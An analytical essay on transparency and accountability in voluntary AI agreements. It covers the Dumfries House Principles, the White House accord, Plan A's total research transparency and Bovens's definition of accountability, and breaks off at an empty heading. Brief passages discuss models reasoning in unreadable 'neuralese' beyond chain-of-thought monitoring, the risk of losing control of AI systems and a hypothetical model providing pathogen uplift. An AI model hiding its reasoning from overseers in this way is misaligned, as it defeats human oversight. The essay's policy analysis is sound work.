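# Radical transparency and accountability in voluntary AI agreements: what they could require in practice

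## What the recent voluntary agreements say

Voluntary AI agreements are published promises by companies about how they will build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Courts and regulators cannot enforce these promises directly, though a company that breaks one may face legal trouble by other routes. Leading companies made commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and some now also answer a questionnaire under the Hiroshima reporting framework. Two more agreements followed in 2026. In September, six companies reached an accord with the White House. In December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks between leaders, published ten principles it had worked out with the industry after a meeting called by King Charles III.

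Both agreements touch on transparency and accountability. Transparency means making information about a system or an organisation available to a stated audience. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

A few other terms recur. A developer, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, trains an AI model or builds one into a product for others. A deployer, which might be a hospital, bank or public office, uses an AI system in its own work. One organisation can be both. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent check of whether an organisation's claims are accurate and its controls are as it describes them. A company can promise evaluations without promising an audit, since a model can go through many evaluations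 without any outsider examining how the company decided to release it.

### How the Dumfries House Principles came about

King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, Scotland, in September 2026. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they included Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar, people from Anthropic, and British AI minister Kanishka Narayan. They met to consider whether they could jointly champion principles for AI that "serves human dignity and benefits societies" (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026).

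Ditchley then ran confidential discussions through the autumn and published the resulting five-page document on 4 December. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace the same day for those who had worked on it. According to Ditchley, they included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies, as well as from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

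The companies therefore helped write the standard by which others may now judge them. This is common in voluntary agreements and useful, because a company is more likely to follow rules it helped shape. But the talks were confidential, so outsiders have no record of which company pressed for a clause or had it softened. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" but did not identify the points in dispute.

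Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the ten headings. In brief:

1. AI is an engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility, and those who hold it should have to answer for it.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
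7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should widen the benefits of education, above all for young and disadvantaged people.

Each heading has a set of "practical implications", which contain most of the concrete detail. Thesis9, drawing on Politico's report, mentions protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation by AI, and a warning that data centres built without community engagement may be politically and environmentally unsustainable. Faisal adds that the sixth principle covers robots and self-driving cars, that the burdens to be shared include energy, water and land use, and that the principle on work covers the entry-level jobs in which young people start. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) also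 quotes the document's reference to "potential existential risks", from a passage on the technology's unintended consequences.

### The wording on transparency, accountability and power

The heading on transparency, "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design", refers to AI and doesn't mention companies. A system might count as transparent because it tells users they are dealing with a machine, because it can show how it reached an answer, or because its developer has published the tests it went through. These involve different work for different audiences, and the third is more a duty of the company than a property of the product. "By design" does indicate when the work should start, because a developer would have to plan for transparency while building the system, which is earlier than most disclosure happens.

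Press summaries have tended to word the sentence more firmly. LaCasse's version says developers "will build" models that are safe, honest and transparent by design, which adds the missing actor and changes "should" to "will". This is a reasonable guess at what the drafters meant, but a developer that fell short could fairly reply that the heading commits it to rather less.

The phrase "radical transparency" does not appear in any of the ten headings, Ditchley's announcement, or LaCasse's account of the White House commitments, so there is no good reason to quote it as the wording of either agreement. Radical transparency makes openness the default, so whoever holds information must justify withholding it. "Transparent by design" is weaker, because a developer could satisfy it by disclosing only what the developer thought useful and explaining nothing about the rest.

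Accountability appears under two headings. The fourth principle reads, "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". This refers to power in general, and reporters have read it in two ways. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, takes it to mean power over the technology, which would chiefly concern the companies that control frontier models. In Faisal's paraphrase, no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through the technology. This wider reading would cover a government that used AI to watch its citizens, or a firm that used it to corner a market, whether or not either had trained a model. The two readings are compatible, and a serious application of the principle would need both.

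"Unaccountable" and "unchecked" each imply a second party, such as a court, parliament, regulator, or board, with the standing to ask questions and act on the answers. The heading does not specify who that party is, so a developer could name its own board, or the public at large, and claim to have complied.

The fifth principle, "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", is the firmest of the ten on this subject. Only this heading and the one on serving people and the environment use the word "must"; the one on transparency uses "should". Here too, news reports differ from the wording. ABC News summarises the principles as requiring that humans always be in control of the technology because the stakes are ultimate. The heading calls for accountability, which would allow a machine to act and a person to answer for it afterwards. It also applies only *where* the stakes are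 ultimate, which excludes most of what AI systems do.

By Faisal's account, decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. By Thesis9's account, anyone facing one of the most serious decisions in which AI played a part should be able to appeal to a human, with examples given from education, health, security and justice. The first safeguard applies before the decision and the second after it. A school that let software rank its applicants would fall outside Faisal's list, but a rejected applicant might still have a claim to an appeal under Thesis9's account.

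Both duties would fall mainly on deployers, because hospitals, courts, armies and schools make the decisions in question, while the technology companies Ditchley names mostly supply the tools. A developer can help by building a system that a doctor or judge can overrule and by recording what the system recommended, but it cannot by itself guarantee that a hospital will have someone on duty to hear the appeal. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles in Ditchley's announcement and said that putting them into practice means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design through use to decommissioning. The ten headings do not divide responsibility by stage.

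### Participants or signatories

News reports differ on whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them "signatories". Faisal reports that the principles have no list of signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the guidelines as "developed with" the companies.

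Faisal's account is better supported. Ditchley, which published the text, refers to "participants" and people who "contributed to the development of the Principles", and doesn't mention signing. The King's Foundation, the charity based at Dumfries House, uses similar language. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, D'Cruz (2026) thanks those who attended the summit and contributed to the principles' development. The only company executive quoted in Ditchley's announcement is George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments. He said "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI", which does not commit OpenAI to following them.

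On this evidence, several companies took part in drafting the principles and at least one has publicly welcomed them. If a company had signed the text, a critic could compare its conduct with what it signed. Without a signature, the critic must first show that the company accepted the principles at all, and a company whose employee only attended the discussions can easily deny that it did. Individual firms could resolve this by declaring in their own names that they adopt the ten principles, which would take very little effort.

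Ditchley says the text aims "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame human values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". LaCasse considers it unclear whether the principles are binding. Thesis9 reports that they create no law, carry no penalties and set up no body to check on the companies, which fits Ditchley's description better.

Thesis9 nonetheless sees an indirect use for the principles, because campaigners, journalists and regulators now have a sentence to quote if a developer that praised them later removes every route to a human appeal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the text, but Thesis9 reports that he told the BBC recent cyber-attacks show companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. His comment addresses the weak point of the arrangement,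 which is that each company still judges its own compliance. The King hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation of these principles", according to ABC News, but neither he nor Ditchley set a date.

### The White House accord

The American agreement is narrower and much more concrete. Six companies that develop frontier models reached it with the White House on 29 September 2026. It goes by two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

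It contains four commitments on how a company organises its own oversight. In early December the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, set deadlines for them. According to LaCasse, who draws on a report by Semafor, two are due by 31 December 2026 and the other two by 31 January 2027.

Each developer is to launch an internal safety team by the end of December. Because the team's members would be employees, its value depends on details that the reported deadline doesn't specify, such as whether the team can delay a release and whether it reports to someone other than the head of the product it is checking.

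*Outside auditors.* The task force expects developers to have "third-party evaluation partnerships" in place by the same date. This is the only commitment that involves an outside party. But LaCasse calls it evaluation, and an evaluation partner may only test a model that the company hands over. A full auditor would also examine whether the company's controls work as it claims. A developer that hired a testing firm on 30 December would seem to have met the deadline as reported, regardless of how much access it gave the firm.

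*Internal controls* are the rules and procedures a company uses to govern its own conduct, such as who may approve a model's release or change its safeguards once it is in use. They are due by the end of January.

Also by the end of January, each developer is to have an independent board committee to review its compliance. The reported wording does not specify whom the committee must be independent of. A board committee can be independent of the managers whose work it reviews and still be part of the company, with members whose first duty is to its shareholders.

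Oddly, safety teams and outside evaluators are to be in place a month before the controls they would presumably examine. The task force may have put first what companies could arrange quickly, since most frontier developers already have safety staff and some dealings with outside testers. Under this schedule, a check in early January could examine models but not yet a finished system of controls.

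Each of the four deadlines is for putting a team, a contract, a procedure or a committee in place. That makes them far easier to check than any of the Dumfries headings, because by 1 February 2027 a developer will either have such a committee or not. It also limits what meeting them can show. LaCasse reports no duty to publish an evaluator's findings, to tell the public who sits on the committee, or to send the committee's conclusions to the task force. A developer could meet all four deadlines and leave the public knowing no more about its models than before. As reported, then, the accord sets up ways to hold developers accountable internally but adds very little public transparency.

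LaCasse writes that the task force and the developers agreed on "binding deadlines", but the same article describes the consequences of missing one as unknown. An earlier IAPP report, which LaCasse links to, called the September commitments "morally binding", which is probably more accurate. A government can show its displeasure informally, and six companies that promised the same thing by the same day can be compared with one another, but neither is a stated penalty. By contrast, a proposal that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sent to Congress in the same week would require developers to make safety disclosures and have a standalone AI regulator enforce the rules.

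### The clauses side by side

The Dumfries clauses in the table come from the published headings and the accounts by Thesis9 and Faisal, and the White House clauses come from LaCasse. "For whom" means the people or body entitled to the information, explanation or remedy. EMPTY means that neither the headings nor those accounts supply an answer.

| Clause | Who must act | What they must do | For whom | By when | What happens otherwise |
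|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries 7: AI "transparent by design" | EMPTY (developers, in LaCasse's reading) | Build transparency into AI systems; no specific act named | EMPTY | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Dumfries 4: power "should not be unaccountable" | Any person, company or country that gains power through AI | Accept some check on that power; kind of check not named | EMPTY | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Dumfries 5: human accountability | EMPTY (in practice, mostly deployers) | Leave decisions to kill, convict, or deny care or freedom to a human | EMPTY | EMPTY | EMPTY |
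| Dumfries, practical implications: appeal to a human | EMPTY (in practice, mostly deployers) | Let people appeal to a human being over the most consequential decisions involving AI | People subject to those decisions | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| White House: internal checks | The six developers | Launch an internal safety team | EMPTY | 31 December 2026 | EMPTY |
| White House: outside auditors | The six developers | Establish a third-party evaluation partnership | EMPTY | 31 December 2026 | EMPTY |
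| White House: internal controls | The six developers | Establish internal controls | EMPTY | 31 January 2027 | EMPTY |
| White House: board committee | The six developers | Establish an independent compliance review committee | EMPTY | 31 January 2027 | EMPTY |

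## What transparency means, and what would make it radical

A promise of transparency commits a company to very little unless it specifies what the company will show, to whom, when, in how much detail, and who decides what to leave out. Two developers could both call themselves transparent even if one posts a summary of its safety tests a month after releasing a model, while the other lets a government laboratory watch the tests as they run and publishes nothing.

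### The five questions

Transparency can cover a result or the process behind it. For example, a developer may publish a model's test score without saying who read it before approving the release.

Who receives the information matters because a customer, a regulator and a rival can each use different kinds. *Transparent to whom* (2018), a paper on algorithms in public and private organisations, argues that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience. A technical file on a website has no such audience if none of its readers can question it.

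The timing of disclosure determines whether outsiders can influence a decision or only complain about it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) gives the example of American environmental law, which involves the public while an agency is still forming its proposal. Most AI disclosure comes after the developer has decided to release a system.

A disclosure can have the wrong answer to *how much detail* by being too vague to check or so long that readers miss the page that matters. *Who decides what to leave out* is the most important of the five questions, because someone who can omit anything can change the other four answers without readers noticing.

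People often confuse transparency with three related ideas. One is explainability, the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a particular output. A developer could publish every record it holds and still be unable to explain its model. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with total access to the system could not say precisely where the fault lay, according to Ananny and Crawford.

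Open weights are also different from transparency. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model on their own computers and modify it. But the weights reveal little about how the developer chose its training data, what its tests found or why it decided to release the model. Publicity is different too, because it aims to attract attention. A press release about a new safety partnership may reach millions of people and contain less information than a technical appendix.

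### Reversing the burden of proof

Radical transparency changes the answer to the last of the five questions. It makes openness the default, so the company has to justify withholding a document. In ordinary corporate practice, outsiders have to explain why they need a document before the company considers handing it over.

The reversal only works if the company discloses that it is withholding something, since nobody can challenge an omission they don't know about. Its reason should be specific to the item and the audience. "Commercial sensitivity" might justify keeping a training method from a competitor, but it is a poor reason for keeping it from a regulator bound to secrecy. Someone other than the company also needs the power to reject the reason, because otherwise the company still decides for itself what to withhold.

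The table compares three common arrangements in their typical forms.

| Question | Ordinary company reporting | Confidential access for a regulator | Full openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shown? | Results and policies the company selects | Whatever the regulator may ask for under its terms of access | Everything, including code, data and internal records |
| To whom? | Anyone | Named officials | Anyone |
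| When? | Usually at release or afterwards | Before a decision, if the terms allow it | As the work happens |
| In how much detail? | Mostly summaries | Potentially complete | Complete |
| Who decides what to leave out? | The company | The regulator and the company, within the terms of access | Nobody, because nothing is left out |

Radical transparency does not exactly match any of these columns. It is less extreme than full openness because it allows secrets that someone has justified. Confidential access could satisfy it for the regulator while telling the public nothing.

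### Total research transparency in Plan A

The most developed radical proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Plan A recommends that the United States and China jointly slow AI research and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would also force more openness from AI laboratories and spread power across more companies and countries. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, listed "total research transparency" as its second principle, after buying time.

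Plan A depends on a deal between governments, so no company could adopt it by signing a pledge. But unlike the White House accord and the Dumfries principles, it details what openness by default would involve in practice.

The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) proposes letting outsiders see nearly everything that a frontier developer's researchers see, including algorithms, code, documentation, experiments and training runs. Model weights, a significant share of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material would stay inside the data centres. Even the developer's staff could not look at the weights directly.

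The proposal separates two kinds of data centre. Inference centres would run finished, approved models for customers. Research centres would house training and experiments, and each would keep two internal databases:

- An *opaque* database would hold the weights, the model's internal signals as it runs, some datasets and some training settings. No human could view its contents directly.
- A *transparent* database would hold all other information, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems.

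Anyone could request material from the transparent database. The research centre would also put anything it released into a free public database, so everyone could see material that one person had requested.

To make weights hard to steal, the plan caps outgoing information at about one megabyte a second and auctions the capacity. A thief who bought all of it would need more than eleven days to copy out one terabyte of weights, and every byte would appear in the public record. Disguising the weights as ordinary research output might still work, so the cap is only one layer of defence.

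Technology companies would still own and operate the research centres. American and Chinese auditors, with monitoring devices on site, would check that each company logged its activity properly. Neither government would have to rely on the other's assurance that it was keeping to the deal.

Any member of the public could also buy computing time in a research centre and get the same access as a company researcher. They could experiment on a half-trained model, watch how training was going, or ask an AI to search the records and write a report. The AI Futures Project considers direct use of models perhaps the most important form of transparency, because evaluation results and general descriptions are much less informative.

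### Why openness would help regulators

Under Plan A, governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and which lines of research justify their risks. The AI Futures Project argues that at current levels of secrecy, a few officials would make these decisions, and the only experts with up-to-date information would work for the companies being regulated. Those experts would have a conflict of interest.

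Sharing the information confidentially with academics and rival companies would help. Rivals have a good reason to point out a competitor's recklessness, but they also share an interest in resisting rules that would bind the whole industry, and a government might choose the wrong academics. If the evidence were public, anyone could write a risk analysis, and officials could draw on work by people they had never thought to consult. Courts and voters could also examine the regulator. If a company complained of political persecution, they could see whether the regulator had acted on evidence.

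Part of the argument for total research transparency is that it would change companies' incentives. Many researchers value being able to read a model's "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. A developer might get a more capable model by letting it reason in a form people can't read, which researchers call "neuralese", and each company has a reason to try this if it suspects that others will. With total transparency, everyone would see such a project start and could copy the result, so the company would take the safety risk for little lasting advantage. If only government auditors could see the work, the company would again have an incentive to pursue neuralese, and also a motive to persuade the auditors that it was harmless.

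This argument is plausible, but the project probably overstates it. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post announcing the scenario, points out that being first has value even when others can copy. A company months ahead in using a method may win customers before its rivals catch up.

A more serious problem is that seeing a dangerous practice doesn't settle who may stop it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, welcomes broad public knowledge of how companies train AI but finds no procedure in the plan for making decisions. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. American regulators want a ban, but their Chinese counterparts don't, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. One of the plan's authors replied that openness plus improvised bargaining would still improve on the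 status quo, and invited a better design. That seems a fair defence of transparency as one part of regulation, but with it the author also concedes that the plan leaves the other parts largely unspecified.

### Cotra's assessment

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the burden of proof ordinarily falls on outsiders. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and wrote the piece just after helping to run its Frontier Risk Report, which studied the danger that companies could lose control of their AI systems. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely relevant to that risk. It could ask whether a model used neuralese, and all four participating companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) said theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training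 process in detail, even though open questions like that help investigators find problems nobody had suspected.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them, and the companies could redact what they liked. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material. When the group could finally talk to a wider range of colleagues, new considerations came up immediately. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes, in a footnote, a friend's comparison to a security inspector who can't have a building's blueprints and must instead ask whether anyone knows of an unlocked door.

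Cotra thinks total transparency would make the rules much easier to work out and enforce. For example, many companies have said they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought. Outsiders can hardly test such a vague promise today. If everyone could see the training, other researchers, including those at rival companies, could object in real time if a company broke the spirit of its promise.

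Even so, Cotra does not expect total transparency to happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system built on outside auditing, which METR is trying to develop, and believes it could achieve a lot. Cotra's account of how restricted access works deserves considerable weight because it is first-hand, but the claimed benefits of total transparency are a prediction, since no frontier developer has tried it.

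### Testing the case for openness

The general case for openness, in AI or elsewhere, rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders need information that only the developer holds.
2. They can understand it once they have it.
3. Developers behave more honestly when others can see what they are doing.
4. Someone will act on what comes to light.
5. Disclosure does less harm than secrecy.

**Outsiders need the information.** This is the best supported of the five. People can learn a good deal by using a released model, but they can't learn what the company knew when releasing it, and they can't use models kept for internal work. METR's experience suggests that even specialists who have the companies' cooperation struggle to get the information they need.

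Transparency assumes that the people who receive information can understand it. Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency as an ideal, and several bear on this assumption. Seeing the inside of a system is different from knowing how it behaves, and a snapshot of a system that changes every week soon goes out of date. An organisation can also comply in bad faith, for example by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of printed paper. Recipients may also lack the time or skill to interpret what they are given.

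Plan A partly meets this objection. Ananny and Crawford stress that people learn about complex systems by interacting with them, and the plan would let outsiders run experiments as well as read files. But computing time costs money, and designing a useful experiment takes training, so most citizens would depend on universities, journalists and campaign groups to do this for them. The premise therefore holds if society pays for these intermediaries as well as publishing information, and is otherwise doubtful.

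Visibility may not make developers more honest. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Ananny and Crawford quote, held that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". But in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that transparency destroys secrecy without necessarily reducing deception, which she considers the real enemy of trust. People who know that their words will become public may "massage the truth". For example, employers write bland references, and officials play down sensitive matters in their reports.

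O'Neill adds that public trust seemed to fall in the same years that openness increased. This is the weaker part of her argument, because the timing doesn't show that one caused the other. The apparent decline also rests largely on opinion polls, which she warns elsewhere in the lectures are a poor guide to whom people actually trust.

Her point about evasion is much stronger, and the AI Futures Project accepts a version of it. If every result were public, a company might avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests for misbehaviour in its own models. Publishing automatic records would make it harder to mislead readers in a report, but it can't reveal the results of tests the company never ran. A developer that promises openness would therefore also need to promise to run certain tests, whatever the results.

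O'Neill proposes making information checkable instead. She argues that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and test that source's reliability. She wants organisations to account for their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. By this standard, a developer could improve public trust more by having a named executive vouch for one precise statement about a model's tests than by releasing thousands of unsorted files.

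Transparency assumes that someone will act on what it reveals. Publicity works on those who can be shamed or punished, but Ananny and Crawford warn that if a corrupt practice continues after its exposure, the public may only grow more cynical. They cite data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, as an industry that has so far withstood calls for openness. A voluntary agreement is vulnerable to this problem because it can expose a failing without giving anyone the authority to correct it.

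**Disclosure does less harm than secrecy.** The objections to this premise differ in strength, and companies gain a good deal by running them together.

*Trade secrets* are the weakest reason for keeping information from everyone. Revealing them mainly hurts the developer, and the AI Futures Project sees that loss as partly a benefit, because shared algorithms would stop one company from pulling far ahead. But a developer that expected to lose every advantage might invest less, and few would volunteer to go first. These problems probably rule out publishing everything under a voluntary agreement, but they are only a weak objection to confidential disclosure to an auditor.

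*Personal data* belongs to someone other than the company, so the company has no right to give it away. Users confide in AI systems about their health, work and relationships. Ananny and Crawford also note that exposure can put vulnerable people within reach of hostile authorities. Plan A combines openness about research with surveillance of users. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would let governments read most AI use as plain text. It would limit fully private use to the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, compared with 100 billion for use with no such protection. The plan's author replied that it would still work with a much larger private share. If so, people can support open research without accepting the surveillance.

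*Security weaknesses* justify delaying publication, but the delay should end once they are fixed. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help attackers. After a fix, disclosure would help other developers and let customers judge how long the weakness had lasted.

The strongest reason for secrecy is that nobody can withdraw dangerous knowledge once it is published. Readers of *AI 2040 Plan A* raised this objection to total research transparency. One argued that newly published techniques might make open-weight models already in circulation dangerously capable. Another preferred plans that governments could later amend, since openness is hard to reverse.

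### Tiered disclosure

The usual reply to these objections is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. A regulator might read a full test report, a vetted researcher an edited version and the public a summary. Ananny and Crawford use two leaks to contrast full and selective disclosure. WikiLeaks released an entire database of Afghan war records, accepting some redactions only when its press partners insisted. Edward Snowden gave material on government surveillance to journalists he trusted, who decided what the public needed to see.

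Plan A includes a tiered alternative, "filtered transparency". Researchers would work inside a security boundary along with American and Chinese auditors, who would have enough access to check compliance and judge safety. The auditors would write reports, and the public might receive redacted versions. Depending on how much was redacted, the result could range from nearly total transparency to the public learning almost nothing.

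Filtering may protect less than its supporters hope. *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency and 47% under the filtered version, largely because researchers would go home with ideas in their heads. Reducing the leak to 14% would require researchers and auditors to stay on site and send nothing out. The AI Futures Project calls these estimates very rough and says its authors are not security experts, so the exact figures deserve little confidence. The explanation for why filtering reduces the leak so little is still persuasive, because people can remember an algorithm far more easily than a trillion numbers.

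When the public accepts a lower tier, it can no longer check conclusions for itself, and it loses the chance that an outsider will catch what the official reviewers missed. Overworked auditors are also easier to fool than a crowd with unpredictable methods. Perhaps most seriously, the public can't tell whether the people with access are doing their job. If a government shared a company's political bias, its auditors might see that bias in a model and let it pass.

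Tiers are still the realistic option for a voluntary agreement, and they can remain radical if the public gets a list of what is withheld. For each item, the list would give the general subject, the reason for withholding it, who has read it in full and when the decision will be reconsidered. A developer that publishes only a summary, without showing where it made cuts, is doing ordinary reporting. With the list, citizens would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would know who the reviewers were and what they had reviewed.

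### A hard case: dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose pre-release tests show that a new model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through a step in making a dangerous pathogen, one that people with similar training had previously failed to complete. Neither full openness nor ordinary company reporting is acceptable in this case. Full openness would mean publishing the model's instructions, while ordinary reporting would let the developer say nothing, or say only that it had "conducted extensive biological testing".

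The public should learn that the developer found the capability, roughly how serious it is, whether the model is in use anywhere and what safeguards now apply. The instructions the model produced, and the prompts used to get them, should stay secret. The developer could reasonably wait a short time, because an announcement would tell thieves which model to steal. But the delay needs a fixed limit, and the statement should come no later than the model's release. People are entitled to know even if the developer decides against release, since the developer's staff may be using the model and someone could still steal it.

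A regulator should hear at once, before the developer decides on release, and should get the full results, the test methods, the planned safeguards and any disagreement among the developer's experts. Only a few qualified specialists should be able to read the dangerous passages, at a secure site, because most officials don't need them and every extra copy adds risk. In a country with no AI regulator, the developer would have to name in advance a public health or security body to inform instead.

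A rival developer needs a warning because its own model, if similarly able, may have the same dangerous capability without the rival knowing. The developer that found the danger should tell the rival what type of task revealed it and which safeguards worked. The rival doesn't need the pathogen instructions or the training methods that made the model better at biology. A detailed test could serve as a guide for misuse, so the developer that found the danger might share it through the regulator, with named biosecurity staff only.

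An auditor should see whatever it needs to determine whether the developer's account is true, including the complete transcripts, the tests that found nothing, and the record of who approved or stopped the release and what they knew at the time. The auditor should then publish its own conclusion and say whether the developer withheld anything from it.

The definition of radical transparency handles this case fairly well. The developer can easily justify withholding the instructions from the public, because readers don't need them to judge the company and publication couldn't be undone. It has no comparable reason to hide that the capability exists, since embarrassment and a possible fall in the share price have nothing to do with the danger. Items between these two are harder to decide. An exact success rate, for instance, would help independent scientists assess the claim but might also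 help a malicious user choose a model. Someone other than the developer should decide whether to publish such items.

Plan A has no obvious place for dangerous biological instructions. Its transparent database is open to requests from anyone, so putting them there would be reckless, and its opaque database is closed to all humans, including auditors. Biological findings would need a third database, open to a few named specialists, with a public list of its contents.

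## What accountability means and how a promise can be enforced

Openness is only useful if someone can act on what it reveals. Accountability gives a particular person or body the standing to do so. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition can also apply to companies.

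### The parts of the definition

Suppose a developer promises to finish testing a model's hacking abilities before release, then releases the model with the tests half done.

The *actor* is whoever has to answer for the conduct in question, which could be the company or the executive who approved the release. The *forum* is the specific person or body the actor answers to, so a statement addressed to the world at large has no forum. Bovens's examples of forums include a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office.

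The actor also has a *duty to explain*. The duty can be formal, as with a court summons, or informal, and an organisation can impose it on itself by volunteering for an audit. A company's voluntary promise can therefore create accountability. But once the company has made the promise, it can't choose whether to give an account, and a press release praising its new model would not count as one.

*Questioning* lets the forum check the explanation. It might ask who knew that the tests were unfinished, or what the results were so far. In its *judgment*, the forum decides whether the conduct was acceptable. It may side with the developer, for example if the early release helped other companies repair an urgent security flaw.

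Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include the possibility of *consequences* or whether explanation and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He uses the broad word "consequences" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still win redress for people. Bad publicity and rewards can also count. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. An outside evaluator of AI models could work in the same way if its findings reached someone with power over the developer.

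Accountability overlaps with several other ideas:

- *Responsibility* concerns who had a task or contributed to an outcome. An engineer can be responsible for a monitoring tool without ever having to explain its failure to anyone.
- *Liability* is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty. A company can settle a lawsuit and explain nothing, while a minister can answer to parliament for a mistake without owing anyone money.
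- *Transparency* supplies information that a forum may need. Bovens considers it a prerequisite for accountability but not enough by itself, because no particular forum has to examine what the actor discloses.
- *Control* covers all the ways of steering conduct, including orders and financial incentives given in advance. Accountability looks back at what happened, although people who expect questions later may behave better now.

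Bovens complains that "accountability", in everyday political use, resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The fourth Dumfries principle is open to this criticism because it names no forum.

### The White House commitments against the definition

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the September accord. Their internal controls are to monitor what each model can do and how well its behaviour matches the developer's intentions. Oversight staff are to have enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems. The board committee is to review internal progress reports on these controls.

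The table applies Bovens's definition to the four commitments as Duball and LaCasse report them.

| Commitment | Who answers to whom | Duty to explain | Questioning | Judgment | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Staff to the team, if managers give it that authority | Missing | No stated right | No stated right | Missing |
| Outside evaluation | The company to the evaluator | Partial: the company must provide something to assess | Depends on the contract | The evaluator reaches findings | Missing |
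| Internal controls | Nobody | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Board committee | Managers to the committee | Managers submit progress reports | Likely, since directors can normally question managers | The committee reviews compliance | None stated, though boards can normally discipline executives |

Internal controls do not meet the test for accountability because they constrain decisions without making people answer to someone else for them. A rule that two executives must approve each release might prevent a bad decision. But if the executives approved a bad release anyway, accountability would require someone else to ask them why.

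Outside evaluation has a different weakness. Evaluators can reach an unfavourable finding, but their only reported relationship is a partnership with the company. If the company chooses and pays them, the most likely consequence of a harsh report is that they lose the work.

The board committee comes closest to meeting the definition, but whether it does depends on who the actor is. If the actor is an executive, the committee can be a forum. Bovens counts superiors as forums and describes how a manager in a chain of command can answer to those above and question those below. A committee of directors could ask the head of research why a model was released early, and could recommend that person's dismissal. But the committee would depend on progress reports that managers write. And if the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes, committee members could lose their seats for pressing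 too hard.

If the actor is the company, the committee can't be the forum, because a board that approved a reckless release would be reviewing its own decision. To contribute to public accountability, the committee would have to report to an outside body that could question its members, such as the White House task force or a regulator. The accord, as reported, doesn't require this.

Bovens lists at least five types of outside forum that public bodies may answer to: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. AI developers already face courts, and some states are setting up administrative offices to receive their reports. Professional forums are largely absent, since AI engineers have no body comparable to the medical tribunals that can judge doctors by the standards of their profession. A developer that claims to answer to "the public" is relying on a social forum, such as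 campaigners and customers, which is the weakest of the five types. Bovens doubts that such groups always qualify as forums, because they often cannot pass judgment or impose a sanction.

### The problem of many hands

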